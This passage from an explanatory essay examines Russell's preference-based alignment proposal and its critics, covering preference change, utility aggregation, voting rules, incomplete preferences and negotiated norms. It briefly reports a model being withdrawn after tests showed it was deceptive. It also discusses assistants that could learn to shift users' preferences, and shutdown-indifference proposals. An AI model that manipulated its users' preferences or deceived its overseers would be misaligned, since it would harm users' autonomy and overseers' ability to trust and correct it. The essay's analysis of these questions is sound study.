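Under the last standard, a plan is acceptable only if every possible self finds it at least as good as the machine doing nothing. The machine then chooses an acceptable plan for which switching to another acceptable plan couldn't make one self better off without making another worse off. In Bob's case, the only acceptable plan is to do nothing.

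The initial-reward standard can also backfire. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A machine optimizing for his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Changing how far ahead the machine plans doesn't reliably help. Influencing Bob brings a benefit under real-time reward only from the third step, so a machine that planned two steps ahead would have no reason to do it. But clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses users' trust later, so only a machine that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

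The researchers conclude that all eight standards either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, even though they assume the machine already knows all the reward functions and how each action changes them. This is a serious problem for Russell's proposal, in which the machine deals with its uncertainty by gathering evidence, because evidence about what each Bob wants can't show the machine which Bob to serve.

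Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic because, even without a theory, people manage to help friends whose preferences change. That is fair, but an assistant used by millions has far more influence than a friend.

### Do assistants change what people want?

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short conversation changes people's preference for AI or human support. They asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute chat. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

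Most of this gap comes from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again, rather than from a shift towards AI. The group sizes in the paper imply that about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second initially wanted an AI.

A longer trial by the same team, run with OpenAI, is better evidence. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (they could choose both). The preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics and 9.5 points among those who could discuss anything, but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned impersonal topics. Because the researchers assigned people to these groups at random, the conversations probably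 caused the shift.

Some of this may be learning, though. In the short experiments, people rated AI as more supportive after trying it than before. If someone finds an assistant better than she expected, it hasn't manipulated her. Carroll's model would count both learning and manipulation as changes in θ, because θ includes beliefs.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas, then fill in a questionnaire about what mattered to them. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or advocate any values. Others read a fixed list of considerations written by AI. Those who chatted gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations depending on the model. The difference had almost disappeared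 by the next task, which participants did without AI.

People's views about AI itself may be quite stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, 92.0% of participants agreed that the preferences about AI behaviour they had written down in 2023 still held in 2025. Over the same period, the share of them using language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. Showing people their own words probably encourages them to agree, so 92% may be a little high.

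These results support Russell's premise that machines can shift preferences, at least modestly. The experiments didn't test his further claim that a machine will learn to shift preferences when it gains by doing so, because no system was rewarded for making its users easier to satisfy.

### Loyal and impartial machines

Even if a machine knew which version of its owner to serve, it would have to decide how much everyone else counts. Russell expects that a machine loyal only to its owner would harm other people for the owner's benefit, according to the forum summary of his book. Making it obey the law wouldn't be enough, because it would look for loopholes, for instance to get its owner the horn of an endangered rhino.

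An impartial machine has the opposite flaw, which Russell calls the "Somalia problem" in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019). A hungry owner comes home and asks her robot for dinner, but it leaves for Somalia, where people need its help more. The robot is right by its own standard, but few people would buy one, so companies have a commercial reason to build loyal machines.

Russell's answer is that machines should take everyone's preferences into account. His starting point for combining them is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It has four premises:

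1. Each person has consistent preferences over gambles, so that a utility function U_i represents them and the person maximises its expected value.
2. The group's preferences are consistent in the same way.
3. Everyone uses the same probabilities.
4. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. If at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first.

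The group must therefore maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, with positive weights. The fourth premise implies that the value of a gamble to the group can depend only on its value to each person. The first two imply that a coin flip between two outcomes is worth the average of their values, both to each person and to the group. Only a weighted sum (plus a constant, which makes no difference) has both properties.

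The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. If two patients need the same kidney and count equally, a weighted sum gives no reason to toss a coin rather than simply give the kidney to one of them, but Diamond argued that the coin toss is fairer.

The theorem also doesn't specify how much weight each person's preferences should get, so it can leave the robot's choice open even with two people. Suppose Ann and Ben share a robot for an evening. It can work for Ann, work for Ben or split its time. These options are worth 1, 0 and 0.6 to Ann, and 0, 1 and 0.6 to Ben. If Ann's weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w, the weighted totals are w, 1 − w and 0.6. The robot should split its time if w is between 0.4 and 0.6, work for Ann if w is higher and work for Ben if it is lower. The theorem permits all three choices.

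Giving people equal weights means nothing until their utilities are on a common scale. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 10 changes none of his choices, since he still ranks every gamble the same way. But with equal weights, the three totals are now in the ratio 1 to 10 to 6.6, so the robot works for Ben all evening. The choices Ann and Ben make for themselves can't show which scale is right. We could set everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1, but then someone who cares very little would count as much as someone who cares a great deal. If we let the scales differ, there may be what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a utility monster, a being that gets so much more out of everything than we do that the total is highest when it gets everything. Russell concedes that we need to understand such comparisons much better.

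### Differing beliefs, sadism and envy

Harsanyi's third premise fails whenever people disagree about the facts. Russell's slides cite a 2018 result for this case by Andrew Critch, Russell and Nishant Desai. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 90% and Ben thinks it is 10%. Both can expect to gain from a deal in which the robot mostly serves Ann if it rains and mostly serves Ben if it doesn't.

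In general, the best deals multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to what happened. If Ann and Ben start with equal weights, and Ann gave rain a probability of 0.9 while Ben gave it 0.1, then Ann counts nine times as much as Ben after it rains. Both would have agreed to this beforehand. But over many predictions, badly informed people would lose nearly all their influence, even if they had no chance to become better informed. A democracy seems unlikely to adopt such a rule.

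A weighted sum also counts preferences that many people think shouldn't count. Ann's utility might be a + c·b, where a is her own wellbeing, b is Ben's and c is how much she cares about him. If c is negative, she gains from his suffering, and a machine that maximizes the weighted sum would have some reason to hurt him. Russell would set c to zero in such cases, as Harsanyi also recommended.

Russell's slides treat pride and envy the same way. If Ann also loses k units for every unit by which Ben is better off than she is, her utility becomes a + c·b − k(b − a), which equals (1 + k)a + (c − k)b. If she envies him more than she cares about him, c − k is negative, and her envy works mathematically just like sadism.

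Removing sadism is easy to accept, but removing envy and pride is harder, because much ordinary ambition is a wish to do better than other people, and ignoring it would mean ignoring a lot of what people want. Removing any preference is also in tension with Russell's first principle, that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. According to the forum post, when Russell is asked about people who want immoral things, he replies that following their preferences is still better than letting one programmer impose his ideals on everyone. But somebody has to decide which preferences to give zero weight, and human behaviour alone can't determine that choice.

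### Voting instead of adding

A machine could avoid comparing utilities by using only people's rankings, as elections do. Social choice theory studies methods like this for combining a group's preferences and judgments. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-wrote, argues that AI developers should use the theory.

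Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings can meet four conditions at once: it produces a consistent group ranking from any set of individual rankings, respects unanimous preferences, ranks each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and doesn't make one person a dictator. Designers therefore have to choose which condition to give up.

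Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Three well-known rules pick three different winners:

- Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C. A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
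- Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest of these results, A's win over B. B then comes first.

Companies that train chatbots on human ratings already use a rule for combining preferences, whether or not they chose it. Some standard forms of RLHF implicitly use Borda count, a voting rule that near-duplicate options can distort, and many of a chatbot's possible answers are near-duplicates. Conitzer and colleagues suggest having a group of people rank the answers, then combining the rankings by an explicit rule before training. People could then see the rule and argue about it, though that wouldn't make it fair. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of later work, similarly treats alignment as a matter of finding fair principles for including people's different values.

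People may also lie about their preferences. Suppose three people rate an answer from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. The average is 5. If the first person reports 0, the average drops to 4, closer to the 3 she wants. The median is 6 either way, so she gains nothing by lying. But this works only in special settings, such as choosing a point on a single scale. In general, every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonesty.

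Assistance games with several people offer another way to discourage lying. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) studies a game in which people first choose among options for themselves, and a robot then acts to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs. Someone can mislead the robot by choosing an option she doesn't like, but she then has to live with that option, which reduces her incentive to mislead. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch et al., 2020) presents a method that makes honesty each person's best policy whatever the others do, without letting one person dictate the outcome, and with more than two possible outcomes. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that ordinary voting can't achieve this. His proof doesn't apply to the method because people do some work of their own before the robot acts,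 and that work has real consequences for them.

This is a neat solution to the problem of lying, but the robot still adds up payoffs, so it needs the common scale that Harsanyi's theorem didn't supply. Voting rules can work without that scale, but someone has to choose the rule and decide who votes. Conitzer and colleagues say that small children and animals may need representatives, and they leave the legal and political questions to further research. They also consider letting groups that disagree have separate AI systems, perhaps one for each country. This would spare minorities from living with a system they dislike, but the systems might come into conflict, and each would serve its whole country as a loyal machine serves its owner.

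## Are preferences the right thing to aim at?

Choosing whose preferences count, and how to combine them, still assumes that a machine should serve preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject this assumption. (Carroll, a Berkeley researcher, also led the work with Russell on changing preferences.) They call the view they oppose preferentism and break it down into four theses:

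| Thesis | Their objection | Their alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility function can represent | People make systematic mistakes, and a utility function leaves out their reasons | Model people's limited thinking and the values they weigh |
| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI should too | Rationality doesn't require a ranking of every pair of options, and the theory doesn't tell us which preferences are acceptable | Build AI with incomplete preferences, or AI that can reason about what people ought to prefer |
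| Aligning AI with one person means satisfying her preferences | Her preferences change, depend on context and may be bad | Hold the AI to the standards of a good assistant |
| Aligning AI with many people means satisfying their combined preferences | We often can't compare different people's preferences, and no developer has an incentive to build an impartial machine | Hold each AI to norms that the people affected agree on |

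In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

Russell accepts the two theses about alignment, since his first principle is that machines should satisfy human preferences. He doesn't believe people are good at maximising anything, but his machine still tries to infer a utility function from their behaviour.

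### Behaviour as evidence

AI researchers usually link behaviour to preferences with a formula called Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person makes choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where U is her utility function and β measures how reliably she picks what is best for her. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and if β is very large she almost never makes a mistake. The formula allows for random slips, but many human mistakes are systematic. People react to how someone words a question, misjudge small probabilities and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. If someone buys overpriced insurance for her phone because she hates losses, a machine using this formula may conclude that she adores the phone.

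Russell replies in *Human Compatible* that machines must model how people actually think. He gives the example of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. Lee wanted to win, but he played some moves that guaranteed defeat because he couldn't calculate far enough ahead. It would be silly to infer from those moves that he wanted to lose.

This is convincing for Go because we already know what Go players want. In general, a machine has to work out both what a person wants and how she makes choices from the same behaviour. Suppose a woman chooses tea over coffee 88% of the time. The formula fits if tea is worth 1 more to her than coffee and β is 2, since 1/(1 + e⁻²) is about 0.88. It fits equally well if *coffee* is worth 1 more and β is −2, meaning that she tends to pick what she likes less. Watching her order more drinks can't show which explanation is right. Zhi-Xuan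 and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a bias towards simpler explanations doesn't reliably rule out absurd ones like the second.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower, an idea called resource rationality. This assumption rules out the perverse tea drinker, explains Lee's mistakes, and gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. Russell could easily accept it, since he helped develop a version of the idea in the 1990s. So the objection is a reason to improve the model of people, but not to change his aim.

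Designers have to specify how people's preferences lead to their choices, because the machine can't work this out from behaviour. Russell wants a prior that gives some weight to every possible preference, but if the machine also gave weight to every possible way of choosing, it would learn nothing about preferences from what people do. It has to start with fairly firm assumptions about human error, and if those are wrong, uncertainty about preferences won't correct them.

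### Wanting something and being right to want it

A machine that knew everyone's preferences perfectly might still have the wrong aim. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes several things an AI could follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and values. Gabriel favours values, meaning that the AI should do what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that the preferences people reveal through their choices can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Adaptive preferences are ones that people have adjusted to poor circumstances. For example, a woman whose family never let her study may not want to, and a machine that satisfies this preference does her little good.

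Russell has replied to this sort of criticism in Gardels, *Human-Compatible AI*, a magazine article that quotes his book at length. Preferences in his broad sense cover anything "from pizza to paradise", so they already include moral concerns. Someone who thinks that eating meat is wrong, for example, prefers futures in which people don't eat it. This also answers Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' suggestion that Russell's target is people's preferences about their own welfare. He adds that "putting in values" is exactly the mistake he wants to avoid, because they are so hard to get right. He isn't much worried about moral dilemmas, since machines could get most of them wrong without causing a catastrophe.

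Preferences, as Russell defines them, include people's moral beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are correct. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that if we record only what people prefer, the change from accepting slavery to rejecting it looks like an arbitrary change of taste. Russell could reasonably reply that a machine that gave enslaved people's preferences equal weight would probably have opposed slavery even while most free people accepted it. But the moral judgment would then come from the rule that everyone counts equally, which the machine didn't learn from anyone's preferences.

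When discussing conflicting cultures, Russell told Gardels that a simple machine maximising the sum of everyone's utilities would automatically reflect people's different values. He also said that if someone's religion requires killing you, your right to life wins "every time", which limits how much weight religious belief can get. Even with such a limit, maximising the sum doesn't guarantee that the right to life wins. Suppose that the victim loses 1,000 units of utility by being killed and that the limit allows each believer to gain at most 1. If 1,001 believers each gain the full unit, the sum favours the killing. A right that wins every time has to be a constraint on the sum, and somebody has to decide to impose it.

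*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It suggests defining values as the criteria people use in choosing, except those that only serve some further end, because researchers can ask people about such criteria. Asking can identify a person's values, but it doesn't determine what to do when they clash with someone else's. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), which Gabriel co-wrote, concludes that people have to settle on principles together, so that nobody simply imposes their own.

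### Two careers

The objections so far grant that each person has a utility function, even if it is hard to find or morally unattractive. Spizzirri (2026) denies this in *The Specification Trap*, relying on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy are often incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them all.

Suppose a woman is choosing between a career in law and one in music. She has thought hard about both and prefers neither. If she found them exactly equally good, a slight increase in the music career's pay would make her prefer it to law. But although she prefers the better-paid music career to the original one, she still doesn't prefer it to law, so she doesn't find the original two careers exactly equally good.

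No utility function can represent this. If she prefers neither law to music nor music to law, the function has to assign them the same number. She prefers better-paid music to music, so better-paid music must have a higher number than both music and law. The function therefore implies that she prefers better-paid music to law, and she doesn't.

A set of functions can represent it. Let one function score careers mainly for security and another mainly for creative freedom:

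| | Law | Music | Better-paid music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| Creative freedom | 10 | 14 | 15 |

She prefers one option to another only when both functions rank it higher. Both rank better-paid music above music, but one puts law first and the other puts it last, so she has no preference between law and either of the others. If the pay rise were worth more than 4 points, both functions would rank better-paid music above law, and she would prefer it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations like this, such as rewards with several separate components.

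Russell's machine also works with a set of functions, but it assumes that one of them is true and is unsure which. Suppose an assistant gives each of the two functions a 50% chance of being the true one. On average, law scores 12 and better-paid music scores 13, so if it had to decide now, it would choose music. If it knew which function was true, it could pick the better career each time and score 14 or 15, for an average of 14.5. It would therefore give up as much as 1.5 points to find out, although there is no answer to find. If she finally picks law because she has to pick something, the assistant will infer that she cares more about security, and it may steer her by that inference for years.

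If both functions are hers, even an assistant that knew everything about her could not rank law against music. Spizzirri points out more generally that assistance games can represent doubt about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. Russell wants the prior to exclude no possible preference, but before the machine has seen any evidence, his framework already excludes the possibility that a person has no utility function.

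Russell could let θ stand for a set of functions, but the proof about the off switch would no longer work as it stands. That proof assumes that an action has a single value U and that the person allows it when U is positive. If an action is worth 3 by one of her functions and −3 by another, neither allowing it nor blocking it is better by both.

A defender of Russell could say that the woman has a preference she hasn't discovered yet, as someone may not know whether she likes a fruit she has never tasted. This must be true of some hard choices. Spizzirri treats Berlin's view as having shown that utility functions are the wrong representation, which is too strong because many people dispute that view. But Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites two decision experiments in which about half of the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational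 preference, so it would be rash to build machines that couldn't consider the possibility that some preferences don't fit those models.

A machine that accepts incomplete preferences still has to act. Spizzirri argues that it must weight the values secretly, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and that asking every time isn't practical. For a career, asking is plainly right. For small decisions, an arbitrary choice seems harmless if the machine is careful about sequences of them. Suppose it exchanges better-paid music for law, and later exchanges law for worse-paid music. She objects to neither exchange, yet she ends up a point worse off on both functions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a fix from recent work by Thornley and by Petersen, in which an agent never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down. Such an agent can have incomplete preferences without being exploitable,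 which weakens a well-known argument that rational agents must maximise expected utility.

Incomplete preferences might even make machines safer. In Thornley's shutdown proposal, a machine has no preference between runs of different lengths, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend that idea to different tasks. An assistant that collects reward for each request has a reason to nudge its user towards requests that are easy to satisfy. Having no preference between sets of requests would remove that reason. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build such an assistant at scale.

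### Russell's remarks in October 2026

In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian report of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said that people think the only solution is to build machines that are perfectly aligned with us and know exactly what we want, a goal he called unattainable. He said he had first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run, and called for governments to certify models before release, as they do with airliners.

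This restates Russell's own view, though it may sound like a concession to his critics. He has never asked anyone to write down human preferences in full, and his second principle is that designers should not assume a machine knows exactly what we want. He had already warned in his 2019 book that a machine's predictions of what people prefer would be "highly uncertain and incomplete".

That is a good reply to critics who think that he has. It doesn't answer Spizzirri, because Russell's proposal still assumes that people have complete preferences, even if the machine doesn't need a complete statement of them. The woman choosing a career has no further preference to state. His remarks don't address Gabriel's worry either, since a machine can aim at the wrong thing however uncertain it is about what people want.

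### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system meet standards suited to its job, which everyone affected would negotiate. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, for example, and an assistant should avoid harmful language. They argue that companies already do something like this, since people who rate a chatbot's answers for RLHF usually judge how helpful or truthful the answers are rather than report what they want for themselves.

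Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what its user wants. It accepts that some choices are hard, so it would help the woman learn about both careers and stay neutral between them. It puts her deeper values ahead of passing requests, lets those values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people. The first of these standards comes straight from the 2016 paper on assistance games, and the assistant still has to learn each user's preferences. The disagreement with Russell is therefore narrower than it seems. Both sides use preferences as evidence, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat them as evidence of the user's underlying values, and think the assistant's role determines what it should do about them.

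Negotiated norms have practical advantages over adding up utilities. No developer has to be impartially benevolent, and ordinary people can argue about a short list of rules. The rules can also protect minorities. For example, the negotiators could give copyright holders a veto over chatbots writing out their stories, even if most users would enjoy it.

It is much less clear who the negotiators are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all relevant stakeholders to take part on fair terms, but say that what makes terms fair is beyond the scope of their paper. Li warns that the results would depend on a society's institutions for participation, so the process could deepen existing inequalities. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that people with bad values may negotiate bad norms. Where bribery is normal, people might agree that an assistant should help with bribes. Kazeev and Phan propose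 a minimum standard that no negotiation can lower, under which AI should be as competent as possible within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. This would stop the assistant from helping with bribes, but it leaves open who sets the standard. They also concede that developers can enforce it only as strictly as the market allows, since users will abandon an assistant that scolds them for wanting a sales pitch.

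If people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms they would agree on if they bargained. But to predict that bargain, a machine has to estimate what each party wants and how much each would give up for it, which brings back preferences and the problem of comparing them. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, each party can run its own system. Where a system could do serious harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can only hope people will at least agree on minimal safety standards.

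Norms also can't anticipate every situation. Suppose a travel assistant must ask before spending more than $200. While its user is in the air, her connecting flight is cancelled. She can't answer messages, and the last hotel room near the airport costs $260. The rule forbids booking it, though she would probably be furious that the assistant obeyed. Adding a principle such as "be helpful and harmless" wouldn't help because, as Spizzirri says, that principle states a conflict without resolving it. Edelman and colleagues have the same complaint about AI companies' written constitutions, which need constant patching as new situations come up. They want "thick" models of value that record why people care about something, so that a machine can extend their reasons to new cases, but they describe this work as still mostly theoretical. Until it matures, the travel assistant will have to estimate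 what its user wants and how likely that estimate is to be wrong, much as it would in an assistance game.
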